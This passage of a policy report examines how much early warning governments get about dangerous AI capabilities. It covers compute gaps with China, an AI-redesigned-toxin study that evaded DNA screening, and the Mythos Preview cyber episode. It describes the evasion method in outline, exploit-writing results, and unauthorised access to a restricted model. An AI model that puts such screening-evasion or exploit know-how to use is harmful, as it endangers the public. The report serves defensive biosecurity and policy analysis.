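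National comparisons of computing power vary widely with what they count. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. That excludes the chips Chinese companies smuggle and the computers they rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which covers all the computing power available to Chinese firms, projects an American advantage of about seven times in 2027 if Washington takes a lenient approach, and 12 times if it enforces strict controls. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count data centres of every kind by power supply, and find 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of just over two. They also note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

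Even a perfect count of the hardware would not show how anyone uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know this unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers. R1 is a warning against inferring ability from hardware, because officials made that inference and were misled.

### Whether public information is enough

Someone planning for the long term could reasonably ignore hidden leads. Marshall's office looked 20 or 30 years ahead, and over that time it hardly matters whether an American company has kept a model private for two months or six. The same goes for decisions about chip exports, which depend on trends in manufacturing. Public data may even be better for these purposes, because outsiders can check it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways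 too, which a single figure for the gap would not measure even if it were accurate.

For decisions about the next few months, however, a government that wants to know how soon a Chinese military unit could have a tool like one just built in San Francisco needs to know when the American company built it. In the illustrative example, the public gap was only seven months, but not knowing the hidden US lead by itself made the true gap uncertain by five months, and data on chips and benchmarks can't reduce that uncertainty.

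Public information may also get worse. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable, which would end the easy testing that CAISI relies on. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may well already have excellent private models. In the United States, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and Axios suggests that companies may now be wary of showing their best work. If both countries hide more, the gap between their public models will be a less reliable measure of the true gap.

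Learning of a large hidden lead could make officials complacent. President Trump was already saying in June that "we're beating China by a lot". But a lead doesn't fix vulnerable software, and a thief who copies the model weights can end it in a day. Officials who don't know about the lead could make the opposite mistake and race against a rival that is further behind than it appears. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic, that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. An official who believes the gap is seven months may refuse a three-month delay to let defenders catch up, but might accept it on learning that the gap is 12 months.

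A company's commercial interests may also affect how large it says the lead is. Officials who can test the unreleased models themselves rely less on the company's claims, though they would still have to guess at the hidden Chinese lead.

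## AI-designed toxins and the time biosecurity needs

The value of early notice depends on how long the defence takes to prepare, and in biology that varies widely. Engineers can update screening software in a week or two, while the fastest vaccine against COVID-19 took most of a year. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, describes the best-documented repair of this kind. The researchers found that AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, and they worked in secret with its makers to fix it.

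### The screening study

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their sequence determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. A laboratory that wants to make a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. The supplier checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of known toxins and parts of viruses. This is a good place for a safeguard because a toxin designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

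AI design tools can propose new protein chains that should fold into much the same shape as an existing protein, which is useful for developing medicines. While preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether these tools could also rewrite a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin, a plant poison. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen the designs. Up to 100% of them got through (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds*), though nobody made any of the proteins.

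The full study covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The researchers generated about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They used software to predict each variant's shape, then scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work as toxins, so they were the most important for screening to catch.

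The four screening tools in the study flagged nearly all the original proteins but did much worse on the redesigned ones, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story in *Science*. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the repair the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to work. The 3% they missed is a share of a set designed to fool them, and real orders differ greatly from that set. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

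It is also unclear how many of the variants would have been poisonous. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory and tested whether they still worked, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025). Some had the right predicted shape but no longer worked. They concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably redesign a protein so that it both evaded screening and kept working. The screening software did have a real flaw, but an attacker who exploited it in 2023 might well have bought something that didn't work.

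### Two weeks, ten months and two years

Horvitz and Wittmann finished their first report on 27 October 2023. The American government learned of the finding at about the same time, through personal contacts. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, came to the workshop with the paper and told the scientists that they probably didn't want to distribute it. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that he also knew people at the White House science office. A biosecurity official there called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a cybersecurity term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

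| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft finds the flaw and tells two suppliers and a few officials |
| One to two weeks later | The main screening tools have a first fix |
| About July 2024 | The team tells suppliers worldwide and points them to the updated software |
| December 2024 | The preprint appears, with sensitive details left out |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

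Participants differ on how long the repair took. Wittmann said on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two, while Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of confidential work. Both can be right, because the first fix dealt with ricin, and the team then had to find out whether it worked on other proteins, improve it and get it to everyone who needed it. The team modelled its response on cyber security emergencies, which often follow the same course.

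Publication took longer than the repair. The first manuscript was deliberately vague, and *Science* rejected it because nobody could have reproduced the work from it, The Tech reports. The team then published the argument and results and placed the rest with IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation. The restricted material has three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with their screening results, and the computer code. Applicants explain who they are and why they need access, and IBBIS gives reasons if it turns them down. This resembles the voluntary review that American cryptographers accepted in 1981, except that the scientists designed the restrictions themselves and no intelligence agency decides who gets access.

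So officials knew within weeks, but the accounts record little that they contributed to the repair beyond McKelvey's advice to keep quiet. The warning was most useful to the handful of companies that write screening software. If Microsoft had told only the White House, the software would have stayed as it was until an official contacted those companies. The government could separately encourage screening through a framework it issued in 2024, which directs federal research money towards suppliers that screen their orders. Officials were rewriting that framework by the time of the podcast.

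The study is an awkward example for the argument about unreleased models, because the design tools were open source. Anyone with the skill could have done the same work when Microsoft did, so there was no lead time, and inspecting a company's unreleased models would not have created any. Microsoft helped by looking for the problem, and Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months with newer tools.

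Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) retested the patched software under harder conditions in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. It still largely worked, though two of the four tools needed further upgrades. They expect the software to become less effective as design tools improve. Its replacement would predict a protein's function even when the sequence is unfamiliar, but nobody has a version ready for everyday use. Patching the existing approach took weeks or months, while developing a new one is likely to take years.

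### Biological response times

COVID-19 provides the clearest timeline for slower defences. Researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later the World Health Organization posted instructions for a laboratory test, which a German team had begun designing before it had the genome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first American test on 4 February, but many laboratories found that the kits didn't work properly, and the FDA didn't let more of them use their own tests until 29 February.

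Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome was published, which the vaccine-funding coalition CEPI uses as its benchmark. Design took very little of that time. Moderna chose its vaccine design within days and was testing the vaccine on volunteers by mid-March. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining months, and nearly everyone was still waiting for a dose at the end of them. In 2021 the G7 governments adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. No new vaccine developed from scratch has met that target.

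Building a stockpile can take even longer, even for a disease that doctors have known for centuries. In November 2001, after the anthrax letters, the US health department ordered 155 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine for delivery by the end of 2002. The FDA did not license the vaccine until August 2007, although officials could have used it in an emergency before then.

| Defence | Time needed | What defenders must have to begin |
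|---|---|---|
| First fix to screening software | 1–2 weeks | Examples that get past the software |
| Fix extended and distributed to suppliers | About 10 months | The same, for many proteins |
| Diagnostic test | 2 days for instructions; 24 days for US authorisation; 49 days for wider US use | The pathogen's genome |
| New vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19; target of 100 | The pathogen's genome |
| Stockpile of smallpox vaccine | 13 months planned for delivery; almost 6 years to a licence | A decision to buy |

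The shortfall, the part of the response time that the lead time does not cover, comes out very differently for the first fix and for the vaccine. Suppose that a developer finds a worrying ability in an unreleased model, and compare a government that hears of it one week before hostile actors could use something similar with one that hears six weeks before. For a screening fix that takes 14 days:

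- with one week's notice, 14 − 7 = 7 days exposed;
- with six weeks' notice, 14 − 42 is below zero, so there is no shortfall.

For a vaccine that takes 326 days:

- with one week's notice, 326 − 7 = 319 days exposed;
- with six weeks' notice, 326 − 42 = 284 days exposed.

Five more weeks of notice would thus close the gap in the first case and reduce it by about a ninth in the second. A government would need almost 11 months of notice to cover the vaccine, and the smallpox order would have needed more than a year even if every delivery had been on time.

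The vaccine figures are too optimistic in one respect, because the 326 days began when scientists already had the virus. A government that learns a model can help people make biological weapons doesn't know which virus an attacker would choose, so six weeks of warning may not make a specific vaccine available any sooner. Officials could use the time to check hospital supplies or fund vaccines for whole families of viruses, but those vaccines take years to develop, and officials have good reason to fund them anyway. By contrast, the tester who discovers the screening problem also has the examples engineers need to fix it.

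### What the developers judged, and whom they told

General-purpose models raise a different worry from protein-design tools because they can advise an amateur on every stage of a project. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 protections, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In one Anthropic trial, people who drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its safety framework. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

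Governments had some notice of both. American and British government testers examined Opus 4 before release, and Britain's AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. The testing was voluntary, and most of what the testers learned remains private.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In its June 2026 system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same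 conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

The public doesn't have direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The safeguards also hinder legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Fable 5 still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

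The US government's formal threshold doesn't cover biological capabilities, because Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities only. The order would cover a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) rated as its first to reach the "Critical" level in cyber security, if the model scored high enough on that benchmark. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at virology would fall outside the order, even if it alarmed its developer.

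### The case for a biological benchmark

The main reason to add one is that companies currently set the thresholds, run the tests and decide what the results mean. They can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated one for new biological and chemical weapons. The evidence behind a finding can be thin. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that most of the evidence depends on expert judgment and that fewer than ten experts may have been involved, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. gentic.news adds that weak measurement favours the finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, which is likely if a company requires proof of danger before it declares one crossed.

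A government could give every developer the same test, with questions drawn from secret knowledge of past weapons programmes. It could also judge for itself whether a change like Anthropic's in August was wise. The results might also reach screening companies, which can act on them in weeks and would probably find them more useful than a ministry planning vaccines would.

A biological benchmark would be harder to build than a cyber one. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer by letting it try on one of their own. Nobody should let a model try to make a dangerous virus, so testers use written questions, expert graders and harmless laboratory tasks to infer whether it could. If the benchmark leaked, it would also show people which questions governments consider most dangerous.

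### Disputed evidence of uplift

The strongest evidence against alarm comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. That is four or five people in each group, too few to exclude a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55%. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

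*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that one reason for the 2025 result was that the models' advice was often wrong. Many people had taken the result as evidence that books and chatbots can't replace skill at the bench. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same problems, so the 2025 result is less reassuring about current models than it first appears, although better advice alone doesn't show that novices would now succeed.

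Other recent evidence is mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. According to the digest *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's tests found that Mythos Preview favoured over-complicated plans and could not reliably tell a workable approach from a hopeless one. Yet in one tabletop exercise with the later Mythos 5, teams of general biologists outperformed teams of specialists.

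The written exercises show much larger effects than the laboratory trial. Planning a weapon is only part of making one, so the trial is the better guide to what an amateur could do. But recruiting novices, teaching them safety and analysing the results take months, and by then the models are out of date. Testing models before release would help only if governments had the laboratories and volunteers ready.

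### Preparing without knowing

Some defences are useful whatever any particular model can do. Monitoring for outbreaks, spare vaccine capacity and good protective equipment work against natural diseases and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), bases its strategy on such defences, with plans for detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and keeping supply chains running. Its premise is that an enemy has less reason to attack a country that would recover quickly. This kind of deterrence matters most against states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, blocking information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a government programme,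 which has to be deterred.

The cost-loss rule also supports such measures, because hospitals and vaccine factories will be useful in the next influenza pandemic even if no attacker ever gets real help from a model.

But preparedness can't fully replace knowledge of models. It is expensive, it competes with other health spending, and governments tend to lose interest between emergencies. Cheaper, more specific work is also short of people. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on securing the supply of synthetic DNA, which it considers the most promising way to buy time. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends a standard screening system that uses AI, because lists of known agents will probably miss AI-designed ones over time. The people who build that system will need to know what the newest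 models can design.

Faster defences also make early warning more valuable. If a vaccine takes 326 days, six weeks' warning helps little at best. If governments met the 100-day target and already had a candidate vaccine for the right family of viruses, the same six weeks could remove almost half of the exposure. Britain is investing in faster defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats.

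## Claude Mythos Preview and US cyber defence, March–May 2026

Microsoft's team could repair DNA screening quickly because only a handful of companies write the software. Far more people and organisations write the rest of the world's code. In early 2026 Anthropic trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and people outside the company would have to fix most of them. Anthropic warned American officials before it announced the model, much as the argument for early knowledge recommends. The episode is therefore an unusually direct test of what a government does with such a warning.

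### How much notice officials had

Early signs in training worried Anthropic, so it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely, the first time it had done this for a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use to 24 February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher Anthropic pays to look for dangerous uses of its models, tried it during a wedding in Bali and was staggered.

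The public learned of the model by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement describing the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Three days later, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

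No published account gives the date of the first private warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote on 10 April that it came at least a month earlier, on or before about 10 March. If that is right, officials knew at least 16 days before the leak and 28 days before the announcement. The estimate is uncertain because Nolan credits Axios, whose 29 March report doesn't give the date of the first warning. But officials can't have known much more than 30 days before the public unless Anthropic spoke to them while it was still training the model.

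| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | −42 |
| About 10 March or earlier | Anthropic warns US officials | −28 or earlier |
| 26 March | The leak reveals the model to the public | −12 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes its first patching figures | +45 |
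| Early June | CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, gets full access | About +60 |

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cyber defence, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks by 7 April, so they learned of it at roughly the same time as the government. Unlike most officials, they could start repairing software.

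Despite the restrictions, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The timing of hostile use therefore depended on Anthropic's own security as well as on how fast its rivals caught up.

### What was new about the model

Earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to attack a system, but poor at writing exploits, which are working methods of doing so. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked for exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though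 the test left out some of the browser's defences and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. Still, Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete exploit.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company's training plans would therefore have given officials little warning of it.

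Other tests also showed a large improvement. On a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% and Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%. Outside testers found that an early version was the first model able to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the same version failed a simulation involving industrial equipment.

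Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its evidence on finding flaws is less conclusive. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

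The sharpest challenge came from the security company AISLE, whose founder, Stanislav Fort, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. AISLE gave the models only the section of code it already knew contained the flaw, while Mythos Preview had searched the whole codebase. Small models could search a large program piece by piece, but they would have to avoid raising false alarms about thousands of harmless pieces. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is largely that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

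AISLE's result weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was decisive in finding flaws, but it has little bearing on the model's lead in exploiting them. It also means officials should have counted two models released in February as a warning. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cyber capability, and Opus 4.6, released the same week, could find unknown flaws in working software. A government that wanted to speed up repairs had public grounds to start then. Officials also learned from Anthropic's private warning that exploits were about to become much easier to write.

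### Briefings, access and the capacity to act

When Anthropic gave its warning, it was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had tried to declare it a supply-chain risk, an unprecedented step against an American company. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but a judge blocked the order in March (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

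Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. It was unclear what the NSA did with the model. Most other organisations using it were scanning their own networks for flaws, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and such a model would help with that too.

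The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks, banks and power plants. Anthropic briefed CISA before the announcement, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported later in April that the agency did not have the model, although the NSA did and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

After the briefing, CISA could have told a water company to expect more attacks. With access to the model, it could also have searched for flaws in the software that water companies use. Even then, someone would have had to check the findings, decide which mattered most and persuade suppliers and utilities to act on them. CISA was badly placed to do this work. It had lost more than a third of its staff, the administration was proposing to cut up to $707 million more from its budget, and Trump's nominee to run it had been waiting over a year for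 Senate confirmation. The acting director told lawmakers that resources were "more limited than I would like."

CISA, the main civilian cyber defence agency, received full access to Mythos Preview in early June, about three months after the first private warnings. It then had both the information and the model, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) cites a US official who said that the White House cyber office had still not set clear parameters for using the model.

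Other parts of the government also received the news late. Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers, who run the government's computer systems, on 7 and 8 May and briefed the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The White House had held calls with technology executives in April. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that such engagement is usually a waste of time unless people are ready to turn it into policy.

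In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. It feared misuse and thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new participants, including power, water and healthcare organisations, which were largely missing from the first group. The new participants had waited eight weeks for access. The White House's worry about misuse was reasonable after the unauthorised access in April, but the delay took time these defenders needed.

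### Finding flaws is fast, fixing them is slow

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. These underpin much of the internet, and volunteers maintain many of them. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how few of the flaws had reached the end of the repair process:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code |
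|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or about 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The total includes some flaws that maintainers asked to receive unchecked.

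Some of the shortfall was temporary. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of the reports were newer than that. Anthropic also missed some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But several maintainers said they were severely overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws that had already been fixed, which would make patching look faster than it was. The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures, and objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check them.

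Companies that repair their own code can fix it much faster. Customers of a new Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the browser. Mozilla had the staff to do this, and it controls how the browser updates.

A patch protects only users who have installed it, and publishing it can put the others at greater risk. With open-source software, an attacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were already known but not yet widely patched. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before describing a flaw publicly, but this delay does little to stop an attacker who can read the patch. Owners of industrial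 equipment are especially exposed. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that patching a device on a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than running a software update.

The response time for a flaw therefore runs from its discovery until the last important user has updated. Estimates of the lead time varied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April that other companies would have similar systems in a few months, and that Chinese models with downloadable weights would follow in 12 to 18 months. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar systems within six to 12 months.

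A rough calculation shows how much a month's notice could have helped. Anthropic expected its open-source scans to produce nearly 3,900 genuine serious flaws. If maintainers had made all 75 patches in the 45 days after the announcement, they were fixing about 1.7 flaws a day and would need more than six years for the rest. If hostile actors had a similar model after 180 days, maintainers working at that pace would finish about 2,160 days too late, and starting 28 days earlier would hardly matter. If maintainers worked ten times faster, they would need 234 days, and starting 28 days earlier would cut the delay from 54 days to 26. If hostile actors instead took a year to get a similar model, maintainers working at the faster pace would finish in time. These estimates exclude the time users take to install the patches.

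More maintainers, or better tools for them, would have done more for open-source software than an earlier briefing to officials. The repair work began when Anthropic and its partners started scanning, so it didn't depend on that briefing. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026).

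### Proposals for the next warning

The episode prompted several plans for giving the government better information. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey (2026) argues that the government has "no reliable way to understand frontier capabilities as they emerge" and can only react. In early May, the administration floated the idea of approving models before release, as it does new drugs, then backed away within 48 hours. Bailey calls the problem partly a "self-inflicted blind spot", because a company can hardly brief the government frankly while the government treats it as a security risk.

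Bailey is right about the lack of expertise and the muddled response. But Anthropic did brief officials during the dispute, probably weeks before the announcement. The administration was therefore warned but still unprepared, which is closer to the failures Betts described than to a lack of warning. Bailey's recommendations partly recognise this. Besides earlier access to companies' test results, he wants CISA, the NSA and infrastructure operators to get such models faster, and CAISI to have more staff and authority.

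*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes indicators to show when AI capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. Each would have a response agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls or more money for automated defence. Grabo's lists of indicators, by contrast, left the response to leaders. Agreeing on the response beforehand might have helped in March, when officials had a warning but no plan. Rosen and Covino also want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to collect information on AI risks and pass it to defenders, and CAISI to test models that companies use only internally. Existing testing agreements appear to cover only models that a company plans to release, which could leave out the most capable ones. Rosen and Covino would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and create a reserve of experts with security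 clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), a July article in War on the Rocks, offers the most detailed plan. It proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent, secure place where intelligence agencies and AI companies would exchange secrets. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote after the government had used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's later models offline. She compares that episode to a pickup game in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

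Companies would tell the centre about dangerous capabilities, suspicious users and signs of foreign targeting. The government would tell companies what it knows about how hostile groups seek weapons, to help them design better safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of models. Regulators and the police could not use what companies shared to punish them. Hersman thinks this protection is essential because a company that shares findings about weapons may break export-control law, so staying silent is safer. She would base the centre on the National Counterterrorism Center and start with biological threats, for which no comparable channel exists.

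A fusion centre would have made little difference to the response to Mythos Preview, since the warning had already reached Washington and the delays came afterwards. It might do more in biology, where companies can't judge a danger properly without secret information about weapons programmes. However, only a few people would have clearance, and fixing DNA screening depended on telling commercial software engineers. To address this, Hersman proposes that the centre issue less secret versions of its reports, so its value would depend on how quickly it could produce them.

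A simpler objection to all three plans is that voluntary disclosure worked. No law required Anthropic to brief the government, but it did so even while suing the Defense Department. "The government has to know about this stuff," Clark said, according to Cyber Daily. If the March dating is right, officials heard about the model within about two weeks of its first internal use, and few compulsory schemes would be faster. The company also paid for much of the early repair work and held back a product it could have sold.

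This reply is persuasive on the narrow question of timing. The case gives little support to the premise that governments learn too late through existing channels, and more to the worry that they waste the time they get. But Anthropic also had something to gain, since announcing a model too dangerous to release attracted enormous attention. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". A company that expected only delays and legal trouble from disclosure might choose against it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan he was most struck by how much everyone relied on the judgment of a few private actors. Clark promised that Anthropic would also talk to officials about its next models, but he could not promise that other companies would do the same.

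## Executive Order 14409 and the models it does not reach

Anthropic chose to warn the American government about Mythos Preview, but two years earlier the law might have required it to. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company training or planning to train a very large AI model to report to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than outside analysts thought any developer had used. A company above it had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its tests for dangerous abilities.

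The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to defence. Commerce therefore justified the reports as defence planning when it proposed a detailed rule in September 2024. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to rely on such models, so the government needed to know which companies could build them, how reliable the models were and how well the companies guarded them. The proposed rule would have required quarterly reports covering work planned for the next six months. Commerce never finalised it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

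The old reporting duty began with training, so it covered even models that a company did not plan to release. But it relied on computing power, which is a poor guide to what a model can do, and on tests the companies ran themselves.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI

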